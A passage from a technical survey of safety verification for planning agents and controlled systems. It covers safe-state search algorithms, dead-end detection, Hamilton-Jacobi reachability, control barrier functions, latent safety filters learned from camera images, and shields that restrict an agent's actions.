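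Suppose TarjanSafe starts in the Yard and tries actions in the order the model lists them. It first takes the short route to the Bay, then checks crossing, which can lead to the Depot or the Edge. The Depot is safe because the robot can stay there, but the Edge leads only to the Fall, so the search marks the Edge as unsafe and rejects crossing. It then tries going back, which leads to the Yard. The Yard is safe because the robot could move between the Yard and the Bay forever. The search has visited five of the six states. If it had tried going back before crossing, it would have visited only the Yard and the Bay.

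This proof depends on the loop as a whole. While the search is still exploring the Yard, it cannot record the Bay as definitely safe, because the Bay's safety depends on the Yard's. TarjanSafe uses Robert Tarjan's 1972 algorithm to detect groups of states that can all reach one another, and it confirms safety only at the state through which it entered such a group.

In the best case, TarjanSafe happens to choose a safe policy with as few states as possible and visits each of them once. No algorithm can do better, since it must check that none of the policy's states is a failure state. But Schmalz and Jain found that the worst case is exponential. Their example has a start state, an end state and d layers of two states between them. Every state has a single action, which may lead to either state in the next layer, and the end state leads back to the start. The model contains no failure states,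 so every state is safe.

All these states belong to one loop, so TarjanSafe cannot confirm any of them as safe until it has finished with the start state. When it reaches a state by a new path, it explores everything beyond that state again. With d layers, it follows all 2ᵈ paths from start to end. With 30 layers, the model has only 62 states but more than a billion paths.

### Combining a quick search with a reliable limit

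Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm, iPI ("improved policy iteration"), avoids this repetition. Policy iteration starts with some policy, finds where it is unsafe, changes it there and checks again. The robot's initial policy might be to go short and then cross. A first pass through the states that this policy can reach marks the Edge as unsafe. The next policy avoids the Edge by going back from the Bay. A second pass finds no unsafe state, which proves the Yard safe.

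The algorithm explores each state at most once per pass, so a pass takes at most about bm steps. If a policy can still reach a marked state from an unmarked start, it must at some point move from an unmarked state to a marked one. The policy would take a better action there if one existed, so every action in that state may lead to a marked state, and the pass marks it too. Each unsuccessful pass therefore marks at least one new state, which limits the algorithm to n passes for n states and a total time at most proportional to bmn. Schmalz and Jain prove this for a simple version of the algorithm and extend it to iPI by a similar argument.

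A single pass can miss an unsafe state. Suppose that state A has one action, which may lead to B or to a failure, and that B leads only back to A. If the search reaches A first, it provisionally accepts B, because B leads to a state that the search is still exploring. It then finds the possible failure and marks A as unsafe, but it does not recheck B. If the start state also has a direct route to B, the search accepts that route, although it leads to A and possibly to failure. Another pass finds that B is unsafe too.

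The three algorithms compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Best case, if the state is safe | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | Number of failure states | Number of transitions, bm |
| TarjanSafe | Number of states in the smallest safe policy | Exponential |
| iPI | Number of states in the smallest safe policy | Number of transitions times number of states, bmn |

Schmalz and Jain tested iPI and TarjanSafe on problems that included stacking blocks, transporting packages, balancing a pendulum and following a car. Each run had a limit of 12 GB of memory and 15 minutes. Across all the problems, the two algorithms performed about equally well, and iPI classified almost every state as safe or unsafe within a second. The safe states often had a nearby loop in which the agent could remain safe. For the unsafe states, the algorithms ruled out every action without having to search far.

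An added problem, based on the game Flappy Bird, tests TarjanSafe's weakness. A bird moves up or down, and each move may also carry it to the right. It has to avoid fixed obstacles, and when it reaches the right-hand side it starts again on the left. Many paths lead to the same position, and all of them belong to one large loop, much as in the layered model. For safe states in this problem, iPI's advantage grew exponentially with the size of the problem. For unsafe states, the two algorithms did not differ significantly, because both could rule out the starting state without following every path.

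The order in which iPI tried actions had little effect on how quickly it guessed a safe policy. The model's own order was fastest, because shuffling the actions or sorting them by a learned policy's preferences took extra time.

Schmalz and Jain call iPI the best current algorithm for deciding whether a state is safe in their setting, but they tested it only against TarjanSafe. In their technical report, they also show how to turn the safety question into an ordinary planning problem. The designer adds an artificial goal as a possible outcome of every action outside the failure set and makes the failure states impossible to leave. Under fairness, a policy is then guaranteed to reach this goal eventually if and only if it can never fail. An existing planner such as PR2 could solve the resulting problem, but comparing it with iPI would have required a translation between modelling languages,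 and researchers are still developing that translation.

### Learning formulas for doomed states

The algorithms so far examine individual states. Steinmetz and colleagues instead look for short formulas that cover many doomed states at once. In classical planning with an avoid condition φ, they call a state doomed if no plan from it reaches the goal without making φ true at some point.

One of their examples has three yes/no variables. In terms of a robot, the goal is to open a door. The robot needs a key to open it, and the key is in a room that the robot must not enter:

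| Action | Requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enter | The robot is outside the room | The robot is in the room |
| Take key | The robot is in the room | The robot has the key |
| Open door | The robot has the key | The door is open |

The avoid condition φ is "the robot is in the room". If the robot starts outside without the key, it cannot open the door without making φ true. A planner that only discards states in which φ is true would discard the state after "enter" and find nothing else to try. In a larger problem, it might explore thousands of other actions before finding that none of them helps.

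The planning literature calls a closed goal-free set a trap. It contains no goal state and no action leads out of it, so an agent inside it can never reach the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues relax this definition to allow goal states where φ is true, and actions that lead out of the set if φ is true just before or just after them. An agent inside such a set can reach the goal only by passing through a state where φ is true.

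In the example, the formula "the robot has no key and the door is shut" describes such a set. No state in it is a goal state. The only way to leave the set is to take the key, which the robot can do only in the forbidden room. The planner can therefore discard any state that matches the formula, however many other variables the model has.

One of the two methods Steinmetz and colleagues use to build these formulas starts with every possible combination of a fixed number of facts, such as two, and treats a state as doomed if it matches any of them. It then deletes combinations that are compatible with reaching the goal, or from which an action could lead to a state that matches none of the remaining combinations. When no more can be deleted, those left form a valid set. Larger combinations can describe more sets of states, but the number of combinations grows quickly with their size, and using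 four or more facts often required too much computation.

The other method learns during the search. When the planner has exhausted a group of states without finding a way to the goal, those states are dead ends. The planner keeps only the facts about each state that it needs to prove this. The resulting formula often covers states that the planner has never visited, which saves work elsewhere in the search.

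### Abstractions refined by counterexamples

Steinmetz and colleagues also use abstraction, which groups states into blocks and plans with the blocks. One block leads to another if an action takes at least one state in the first to a state in the second, so every plan in the original model has a matching path between blocks. If every path from a block to the goal passes through a block in which φ is true everywhere, no state in the starting block can reach the goal without passing through a state where φ is true.

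Some paths between blocks match no real plan. If the blocks ignore whether the robot has the key, the block "outside the room, door shut" leads directly to "outside the room, door open", because the robot has the key in some of the first block's states. The abstraction therefore appears to contain a plan that avoids the room.

The planner tests such a path by trying to carry it out from the real initial state. Here the path fails at once because the robot has no key to open the door. The planner uses the failed path as a counterexample to split the block into states with the key and states without it. After the split, every path from the robot's initial block goes through the forbidden room, which proves that no acceptable plan exists.

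In general, the planner starts with a single block and keeps splitting until it has a proof, a plan, or as many blocks as the designer allows. A path can fail because an action is unavailable, an action leads to a different block than expected, or the final state does not satisfy the goal. Steinmetz and colleagues added a fourth reason, that φ becomes true along the way. In an "integrated" version, the planner checks for this while it tests the path. In a "detached" version, it first splits any block on the path where φ is true in some states and false in others, then looks for other errors.

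They compared these methods with compilation, which rewrites φ as part of the ordinary planning problem, and with simple pruning, which discards a state only when φ is already true in it. Some test problems were established benchmarks that they rewrote to state the avoid condition explicitly. Others were transport problems in which the vehicles must not use certain combinations of roads. Each run had 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory. The table shows how many problems each method solved. "Closed sets" combines formulas of two facts with learning during the search, and the compilation and abstraction columns show the best result for each among the variants tested:

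| Task | Problems | Compilation | Simple pruning | Closed sets | Integrated abstraction | Detached abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find any plan | 573 | 152 | 271 | 279 | 262 | 162 |
| Find the cheapest plan | 573 | 110 | 192 | 198 | 184 | 88 |
| Prove that no plan exists | 290 | 65 | 83 | 139 | 86 | 101 |

Compilation did worst on two of the three tasks, largely because its formulas can grow exponentially when the planner converts them to a standard form. Simple pruning easily outperformed it, even though pruning cannot look ahead.

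The new methods helped most when no acceptable plan existed. In Cave Diving, where hiring one diver may rule out hiring others, closed sets proved all 20 unsolvable problems unsolvable, detached abstraction proved 16 and simple pruning proved seven. Closed sets also proved 21 of the 64 unsolvable road problems for planetary rovers, while simple pruning proved none. When a plan did exist, closed sets had only a small advantage, and abstraction usually took more computation than it saved. In three of the rewritten benchmarks, the only states doomed by φ were those where φ was already true, so looking ahead could not find any other states to avoid.

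Abstraction also had to take φ into account when splitting blocks, because the original splitting method, which ignores φ, found extra doomed states in almost none of the problems.

Like dead ends, these formulas depend on the goal. If the goal is to return the robot to its charger instead of opening the door, having no key is no longer a dead end. The planner would have to recompute its formulas for each new goal.

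### Finding the faulty decisions of learned policies

Forward checks are particularly useful for testing policies that an agent learned by trial and error. A neural network may choose good actions nearly all the time, but there is no guarantee that it always will. When a run ends in failure, the developer wants to know which decision made the failure possible and whether any policy could have prevented it.

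Jain and colleagues first look for unsafe runs, using a tester that follows the learned policy from a random initial state. When an action has several possible outcomes, the tester favours those that seem closest to failure. For a truck that must not pass the end of a line, for example, it could favour outcomes that leave the truck closer to the end. This approach found many more unsafe runs than choosing outcomes at random, although neither approach found any in the block-stacking problems.

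The tester then works backwards along the unsafe run, using an algorithm such as TarjanSafe to check whether each state is safe. If a learned policy takes the robot from the Yard to the Bay, the Edge and the Fall, the tester finds that the Edge is unsafe and the Bay is safe, so the fault is crossing from the Bay to the Edge. The tester stores each result and can reuse it when checking earlier states.

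A run may contain more than one fault, because an agent in an unsafe state can return to a safe one by luck and then make another bad decision.

In the experiments, TarjanSafe decided almost all the states in a fraction of a second. It identified at least one fault in 86% of the unsafe runs, and almost always just one. Value iteration nearly always ran out of memory while listing the states. LRTDP, a search algorithm originally developed for models with probabilities, did slightly better than TarjanSafe on the hardest unsafe states.

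Jain and colleagues also tried a restricted check, which looks only for safe policies that depart from the learned one at most once or twice in any run. If one changed decision is enough, the repair is likely to be simple. A robot in the Bay needs two changes. It can go back to the Yard, but the learned policy would then send it to the Bay again and across, so it must also switch from the short way to the long way. In the experiments, the check that allowed a single departure missed a considerable share of the avoidable failures. It was also slower at proving states safe, because the search could no longer use loops that depart from the learned policy on every round.

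In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues repair such faults in policies that add up the scores of many decision trees and choose the action with the highest total. For each fault, they change the scores just enough that the policy no longer chooses the faulty action in that state. They then look for new faults and repeat.

On one delivery problem, the policy was initially unsafe from every starting state in the test. After repair it was unsafe from 1.2% of them, and the share of runs that reached the goal rose from zero to 98.8%. A simpler repair, which blocked only the same faulty decisions, left the policy unsafe from 95.3% of starting states. The small score changes in the first repair evidently also prevented many similar faults that the tester had not found.

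Repairs sometimes made the policy less useful. In one block-stacking problem, the share of successful runs fell from about 92% to 37% because the repaired policy began to loop. In a delivery problem, icy roads made every policy unsafe, so no repair could reduce the share of unsafe starting states.

Even after every fault that the tester finds is fixed, proving that none remain requires checking every run that the policy could produce. Cascioli and colleagues used verification programs for this and proved the final policy safe in six of their benchmark problems, but many other attempts reached the 12-hour limit. One of these programs groups states into blocks and uses counterexamples to refine the blocks, much as Steinmetz and colleagues do. Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, in *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, extend this method to models that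 give the probabilities of outcomes.

### When a complete map is worth its cost

A complete map is the better choice when the model is small enough for the planner to compute one. At one bit per state, a map of a billion states takes about 125 MB. The planner computes it once and can then check any state almost instantly, though some entries may become wrong if engineers alter the model.

For a model with 10¹⁴⁷ combinations, the planner has to rely on forward checks unless the unsafe region has an unusually compact description. For models of intermediate size, the choice depends on how many checks the agent will need. If a model has 100 million transitions and a typical check examines 1,000 of them, about 100,000 checks take as much work as mapping the whole unsafe region. If the planner stores its results, as Jain and colleagues' tester does, later checks take less work and the break-even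 point comes later.

A forward search can also miss a deadline. Looking up a state in a map takes a predictable time, but a search that usually finishes within a second may occasionally take minutes. A developer testing a policy overnight can wait for the result, but a moving vehicle has to treat a state as unsafe if the search does not finish in time, and may therefore refuse harmless actions.

An agent that follows the policy the search found needs only one safety proof. As long as the model is right, that policy keeps the agent safe whatever outcomes occur. The agent needs a new proof only before it departs from the policy. For example, if the planner has proved the Yard safe by way of the Tunnel, it still has to check the Bay before the robot takes the short route.

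Questions about the whole system are harder to answer with proofs about individual states. An engineer may want to know whether a robot is safe from every starting position, or how much better brakes would shrink the unsafe region. The engineer can answer both questions with a complete map of the unsafe states. Without one, the engineer can check a sample of states, but states outside the sample may still be unsafe.

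## Reachability analysis for systems that move continuously

A car's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a planner cannot mark the car's unsafe states one by one. In simple cases, a formula can replace the list. Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a wall at distance d. It cannot steer, and its brakes can slow it by at most a. It needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so it is unsafe if

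v²/(2a) ≥ d

A car moving at 20 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 5 m/s every second, needs 40 m to stop. If a wall is 30 m ahead, the car is already in an unsafe state, because even with the brakes fully on it will hit the wall two seconds later at 10 m/s.

Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. The term goes back to an article by Fraichard and Asama, which *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) cites along with later work on emergency braking in crashes between motorcycles and cars. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) adapts the definition to paths of unlimited length:

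ICS = { x : every feasible path from x passes through a forbidden state }

The unlimited length matters for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in mid-air. To be safe, it needs a path it can follow forever, such as a circle. When nothing disturbs the vehicle, the inevitable collision states are exactly the unsafe region.

As in finite models, the region is only as accurate as the model used to compute it. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) makes this point for vehicles. If a wet road halves the car's braking, the car needs 80 m to stop instead of 40 m, and a planner that still uses 40 m will treat many unsafe states as safe.

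A planner can often avoid inevitable collision states without computing all of them, because finding one safe manoeuvre from a state proves that state safe. *Priority-based intersection management with kinodynamic constraints* (2013) uses braking as that manoeuvre for vehicles crossing an intersection. Each vehicle starts in a state from which it can brake without a collision, and the planner only allows steps that end in another such state, so the vehicle can always brake safely. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) applies a similar rule to a drone in a maze, planning a braking path that begins two steps before any possible collision. However, braking may fail where swerving would succeed, so these planners may avoid some states that are safe.

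### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the whole unsafe region. The designer first chooses a function h that is positive outside the failure set and zero or negative inside it. For the car, h can be the distance to the wall, counted as negative beyond the wall's surface. The value function V then gives the lowest h that the system will ever reach under the best possible control:

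V(s) = max over policies of ( min over future times of h )

The sign of h shows whether failure has already happened, and the sign of V shows whether the system can still avoid it. For the car, the best policy is to brake fully, so

V(d, v) = d − v²/(2a)

When the car is 30 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, h is 30 but V is −10, because the car needs 40 m to stop. Papers differ on whether a value of exactly zero counts as failure, which affects only the boundary of the region. Here zero counts as failure, because a car that stops exactly at the wall touches it.

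If time advances in steps and f(s, a) is the state that follows s after action a, the value function satisfies

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

This resembles the update for finite models, except that high values of V are now safe and V also measures how close the system will come to failure.

In continuous time, the method can also allow for disturbances such as wind. As in finite models, it treats the problem as a game against an imaginary opponent, who now chooses the disturbance. Qadri and colleagues give the equation for this game, where a is now the control, e the disturbance and f the rate at which the state changes:

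min{ h(s) − V(s, t), ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over e of ∇V · f(s, a, e, t) } = 0

Time t is zero at the end of the period under study and negative before it, and V(s, 0) = h(s). The first term keeps V from exceeding h, since the lowest value h takes from now on cannot be higher than its present value. In the second term, ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as the state moves. Until h reaches its lowest value, V stays constant along a run in which both sides play optimally, so the second term is zero.

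The car's formula passes this test. Its distance changes at the rate −v, and braking at strength u changes its speed at the rate −u, which gives

∇V · f = −v + v u/a

Full braking, u = a, makes this zero. V does not depend on t once the period is long enough for the car to stop, so the second term is zero. The first term is v²/(2a), which is never negative, so the smaller of the two terms is zero, as the equation requires. If a slope can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s², the opponent always chooses the full reduction. The car then needs 50 m to stop instead of 40 m.

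A solver starts with V = h and extends the period step by step. For the car at 30 m, V is 30 for a period of zero seconds, 12.5 for one second, 0 for two and −10 for four. V stays at −10 for longer periods because the car would have stopped. Like each round of backward propagation, each extension can add unsafe states from which failure takes longer to arrive. The final unsafe region is the backward reachable tube, the same set that ideal learning from demonstrations recovers. Some papers, such as *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025), call it a backward reachable set.

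The solution also provides a policy of choosing the action that leads to the highest V. The method works for nonlinear systems and failure sets of any shape. Qadri and colleagues note that it returns the smallest possible unsafe region, so in theory it rules out no state unnecessarily.

### Forward and backward reachable sets

A forward reachable set contains every state a system may reach from a given start. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) uses forward sets to check a policy in a finite model. The algorithm collects all the states the policy may lead to after one step, after two, and so on up to N. The policy passes if a fallback controller could keep the agent safe starting from each of these states.

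Suppose the car's plan is to hold 20 m/s for one second and then brake fully, with the slope again reducing the braking to between 4 and 5 m/s². If the car starts 75 m from the wall, it begins to brake at 55 m and stops between 5 and 15 m from the wall. The plan is safe from 75 m, but a planner would have to repeat the calculation for a start at 65 m or for a plan that waits two seconds. The backward calculation gives a single condition, v²/8 ≥ d, that classifies every combination of speed v and distance d as safe or unsafe.

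A forward check takes less computation when there is only one plan to test, but it covers only a limited period, so it must also test whether the final state is safe. That test requires some knowledge of the safe set. Jin and colleagues assume that a designer has already supplied the fallback controller and the set of states in which it works.

### From grids to neural networks

Most systems have no simple formula for V, so the standard solvers compute it at the points of a grid. The number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable:

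| State variables | Example | Grid points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Distance and speed of a car facing a wall | 10,000 |
| 3 | Position and heading of a car on a plane | 1 million |
| 6 | Position and velocity in three dimensions | 1 trillion |
| 12 | The same for a drone, with its orientation and rotation | 10²⁴ |

At four bytes per value, six variables already need 4 TB for a single copy of V. Doubling the resolution multiplies that by 64.

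A neural network stores V in a fixed number of parameters instead. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its estimates through trial and error, adjusts these parameters on sampled states, so it never has to visit every grid point. Many researchers train the network with a slightly different equation, where γ is a discount factor just below 1:

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

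As in finite models, the original equation can have more than one solution, but the discounted equation has only one, and repeated updates converge to it.

Discounting also gives less weight to distant failures. Suppose h is 1 until an unavoidable crash and −1 from then on. A state k steps before the crash then has the value 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, this is positive if the crash is 69 or more steps away, so the car would count as safe even though it cannot avoid the crash. A γ closer to 1 raises this threshold.

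Training also introduces errors. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, measured them for a simulated car that moves at a constant 1 m/s and has to steer around an obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m. They compared a neural value function with a grid solution, which is feasible to compute for three variables. The network wrongly classified 1.1% of all states as safe, or one in 20 of the unsafe states. Its policy avoided the obstacle from 246 of 250 safe starting states. These are good results, but the grid solution revealed the errors, and engineers would not have one for a system with 12 variables.

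### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function offers a simpler test for each action. It is a function B that is zero or positive in the states where the designer wants to keep the system. In the form that Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, use, every action must satisfy

dB/dt ≥ −α B

for some positive constant α. B may fall, but it has to fall more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it may not fall at all. A system that starts with B above zero therefore never goes below it.

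The simplest case is a slow robot that can directly set its speed u toward a wall. If B is the distance d to the wall, then dB/dt = −u and the condition becomes u ≤ αd. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may move at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 m from the wall and up to 1 m/s when it is 2 m away.

The same function does not work for the car. Its distance falls at the rate v, which braking can reduce only gradually, so the car may already be breaking the condition with no action that would satisfy it immediately. A better choice is the value function from before, B = d − v²/(2a). The condition on the braking strength u is then

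v (1 − u/a) ≤ α B

At 20 m/s, with a = 5 and α = 0.5, the car must brake at at least 2.5 m/s² when it is 60 m from the wall, about 4.4 m/s² at 45 m and the full 5 m/s² at 40 m. It can always comply, because the required braking never exceeds 5 m/s² while B is zero or positive.

A barrier function is valid only if every state in the protected set has an action that satisfies the condition. Suppose an engineer overestimates the brakes and uses B = d − v²/16, which would be correct for braking at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s and 25 m from the wall, B is zero and the condition requires braking at 8 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 5. B is also positive in many states from which a crash is inevitable.

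States where a barrier function leaves a vehicle no permitted action are harder to find when the vehicle has several controls and the obstacles move. *SC3BF* (2026) presents a barrier function for avoiding moving obstacles and proves that, for any input limits and any maximum obstacle speed, suitable parameters exist that always leave the vehicle a permitted action within those limits. The proof handles contact between vehicle and obstacle separately. There is no general method for such proofs. A designer could compute the exact value function and use it as the barrier where it is smooth enough, but the grid needed to compute it can become too large. A more cautious function may be easier to verify, but it forbids some safe states.

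### Safety values from camera images

So far, the designer has had to choose the state variables and write h by hand, which is difficult for a failure such as spilling sweets from an open bag. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy let a robot learn both from camera images. Their method has three stages:

1. A world model learns to compress each image into a list of numbers, the latent state, and to predict how an action will change it.
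2. A classifier learns from labelled images which latent states show a failure. Its output takes the place of h.
3. Reinforcement learning computes V from runs that the world model simulates, so the real robot does not have to fail during this stage.

The result is a latent safety filter, a shield that works on latent states. It predicts the outcome of each proposed action and replaces the action if V would fall below a set limit. The researchers put this limit above zero, at 0.3 or 0.4, to allow for errors and delays.

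The first test of the method used a car with three state variables and training data from 2,000 runs of random driving. Although the filter worked from images, it was nearly as accurate as a network given the true state, and its policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 safe starting states. When the training data contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

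In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. It could touch, push or tilt the red blocks, so a rule against collisions would have been wrong. In one test sequence, the blocks were down at step 28, and the filter detected that they would fall at step 14. The researchers compared it with SQRL, an earlier method that blocks actions whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold. Each method had 50 runs:

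| Filter | Lifted safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The lead over the first SQRL setting is only four runs out of 50. The stronger evidence is that SQRL achieved a similar failure rate only by preventing the robot from finishing most of its tasks.

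A real robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles. Sweets spilled in 150 of the 1,300 training runs. A deliberately poor policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs with or without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two of the three kinds of M&M's bag. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognised the new bags as similar, but the world model could not predict how the stiffer material would behave.

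World models can also make false predictions about situations missing from their training data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a car driving into a forbidden area that was not in the model's training data. The model predicts that the car will jump to a safe place, so the filter detects no danger. The paper's method, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and treats strong disagreement between them as a failure, so V also steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations.

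In a simulated test of UNISafe, an arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three, from 1,000 starting positions. It failed in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. Another version, which did not separate unfamiliarity from ordinary randomness, failed in 18% of runs but left the task unfinished in 28%, compared with 8% for UNISafe.

Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a road with a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The networks still agreed, and UNISafe let the car crash. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder derives from the next image. When the difference grows, the filter uses the lowest V from a wider range of states around its next prediction.

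They also ran 480 trials on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the world model received delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best competing filter. However, it needs about 40 milliseconds per decision instead of 18, and it reacts only after the model has made a visible error, which may be too late for a sudden failure.

Learned value functions also have limits as control barrier functions, and *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and Man, 2025) identifies two reasons. First, a barrier condition depends on how fast a value changes, but the classifier indicates whether a state is a failure, and the size of its output may not show how near a failure is. Second, reinforcement learning trains V mainly on the safest policy's actions, so V can be inaccurate for actions the robot's ordinary policy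 proposes.

A value function also applies to only one failure set, so adding a prohibition normally requires training a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) trains a single filter on many possible prohibitions, each given as an image. During operation, the user provides an image of what the robot should avoid, and the filter treats all sufficiently similar latent states as failures.

### Guarantees when the state itself is learned

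Even a perfect solution in latent space would guarantee safety only within the world model. An encoder discards most of an image, possibly including details that matter for safety. A safe real state and an unsafe one can then have the same latent state, so the filter has to treat them the same way.

Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which this defeats every filter. It has two variables, and the encoder keeps only x₁. The state is safe while

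h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0

For example, x₁ could be a robot's position, which a camera shows, and x₂ the excess temperature of its load, which the camera does not show. Let x₁ stay at 0 while x₂ doubles every second. If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there and the system is safe forever, but if it starts at 0.01, h becomes negative within seven seconds. The latent state is 0 throughout both runs, and the world model predicts it without error. A check that uses only latent states and actions therefore cannot tell the runs apart, even if it looks for prediction errors, as Cao and Bansal's does.

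A guarantee is possible if the hidden variable can do only limited harm, for example because it shrinks by itself. Let γ now be the largest error in the world model's predicted rate of change, L the steepest slope of the latent barrier function and α the constant in its condition. Let D be the most that true safety can fall between a reference state and any other reachable state that looks the same to the encoder. If the barrier never overstates the safety of the reference states, then

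h ≥ −( Lγ/α + D )

The first part of the margin accounts for prediction errors, and the second for information that the encoder discards. Because the bound is negative, designers must build the margin into the barrier and recheck the condition before they can guarantee h ≥ 0. In tests with a pole balanced on a cart, D indicated which encoders gave a useful bound, but the prediction error did not.

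Calculating D requires the true state, which is often unavailable on a real robot. A statistical guarantee requires only recorded actions, labeled by whether they turned out safe. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) used unsafe actions held out of training to set each filter's threshold, so that a new unsafe action from the same source would pass with a probability of at most 2%. This works for any encoder, but a filter with a poor encoder has to refuse more safe actions to meet the limit.

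In their test, a planner steered a ball through a simulated maze. The ball's own sensors gave its position and speed, but only the camera showed a block in its way. They compared three encoders. The first was the planner's own, trained without safety labels. The second had the same design but also learned to predict the labels, and the third was a separate encoder trained only for safety:

| Encoder | Unsafe actions accepted | Accepted when the block was the hazard | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
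|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Planner's design, with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% limit within statistical error, but the first accepted 15.3% of the actions that were unsafe because of the block. The limit applies to the average over all hazards, and the filter could recognise most of the other hazards from the ball's position and speed. When the researchers moved only the block, so that the same action was safe in one scene and unsafe in the other, the first filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs. The block was visible in the images, but the encoder had not kept the information about it.

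With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a filter, and the share of runs ending in a collision fell from 48% to 7%. But the 2% limit does not strictly apply to those runs, because the researchers set the threshold using random actions rather than actions chosen by a planner.

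## Shields: filtering actions with the safe set

Once a planner has identified which states are safe, it can use a shield to protect an agent whose decisions nobody has checked, such as a neural network still learning by trial and error. The shield checks each action the agent proposes and allows only those that cannot lead to an unsafe state.

### The rule and its proof

Let S be the safe set. As before, A(s) contains the actions available in state s, and T(s, a) contains the possible outcomes of action a there. In a safe state s, the shield allows

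Allowed(s) = { a in A(s) : every state in T(s, a) is in S }

In the Yard and Bay example, the only action the shield blocks in a safe state is crossing, which can lead to the Edge. The shield checks only one step ahead, which is enough because the safe set already accounts for everything that could happen later.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) calls the safe set inductive, meaning that every safe state has an action whose outcomes are all safe. To see why, note that if a state s is safe, then by definition some policy π avoids the failure set from s whatever outcomes occur. Let a be the first action of π from s, and s′ any outcome of a. If π could reach the failure set from s′, it could also reach it from s by way of s′, which contradicts the choice of π. So s′ is safe, and the shield allows a.

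An agent that starts in S and takes only allowed actions never reaches a failure state. S contains no failure states, and each allowed action leads to a state in S where the agent again has at least one allowed action. The proof holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so it applies to a well-trained network, a random one, and one that changes during training.

The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning that it never interferes with a policy that is already safe. Such a policy never enters the unsafe region, because it could fail from there, so every action it takes has only safe outcomes and the shield allows it.

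No shield could allow more actions and still guarantee that the agent avoids failure, because once the agent is in an unsafe state, no later decision can rule out failure. However, the shield blocks some actions that would usually turn out well, such as crossing the Bay.

The proof that the agent stays safe requires only that S contains no failure states and that every state in S has an action whose outcomes all stay in S. A designer who cannot compute the whole safe set can use any smaller set that meets both conditions. The Yard, the Tunnel and the Depot form such a set, because the robot can always take the Tunnel. A shield based on these three states would be just as safe, but it would block the short way into the Bay, even for a robot that always turned back.

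### What the guarantee assumes

The proof assumes that the model is correct, that the shield knows the current state and that the agent starts in a safe one.

A correct model includes every outcome an action can have. If the engineers overlook a dangerous outcome, the shield will allow the action. Koenighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep an agent out of any state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an obstacle.

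However, the model can leave out everything that does not affect safety. Koenighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone, whose model can omit the temperature and the destination. Such omissions can make a model much smaller. They report that current methods can handle models with billions of states, but that real applications may need far larger ones.

An error about the current state can be as dangerous as an error in the model. Suppose the car from the previous section is 35 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, so it needs 40 m to stop. If its speedometer shows 15 m/s, the shield calculates a stopping distance of 22.5 m and treats the car as safe. When an agent can observe only part of the state, its shield has to be more cautious.

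An agent that starts in an unsafe state, such as the Edge, has no allowed action. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend giving the shield a fallback for this case, such as braking, landing or taking the least risky action. If the absolute rule leaves a drone with no safe state, for example because another aircraft flies erratically, its designers may prefer a shield that tolerates a small probability of failure.

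### Lists of allowed actions and replaced actions

A shield can apply the rule before or after the agent chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it if the rule forbids it. The latent safety filters described earlier are post-shields.

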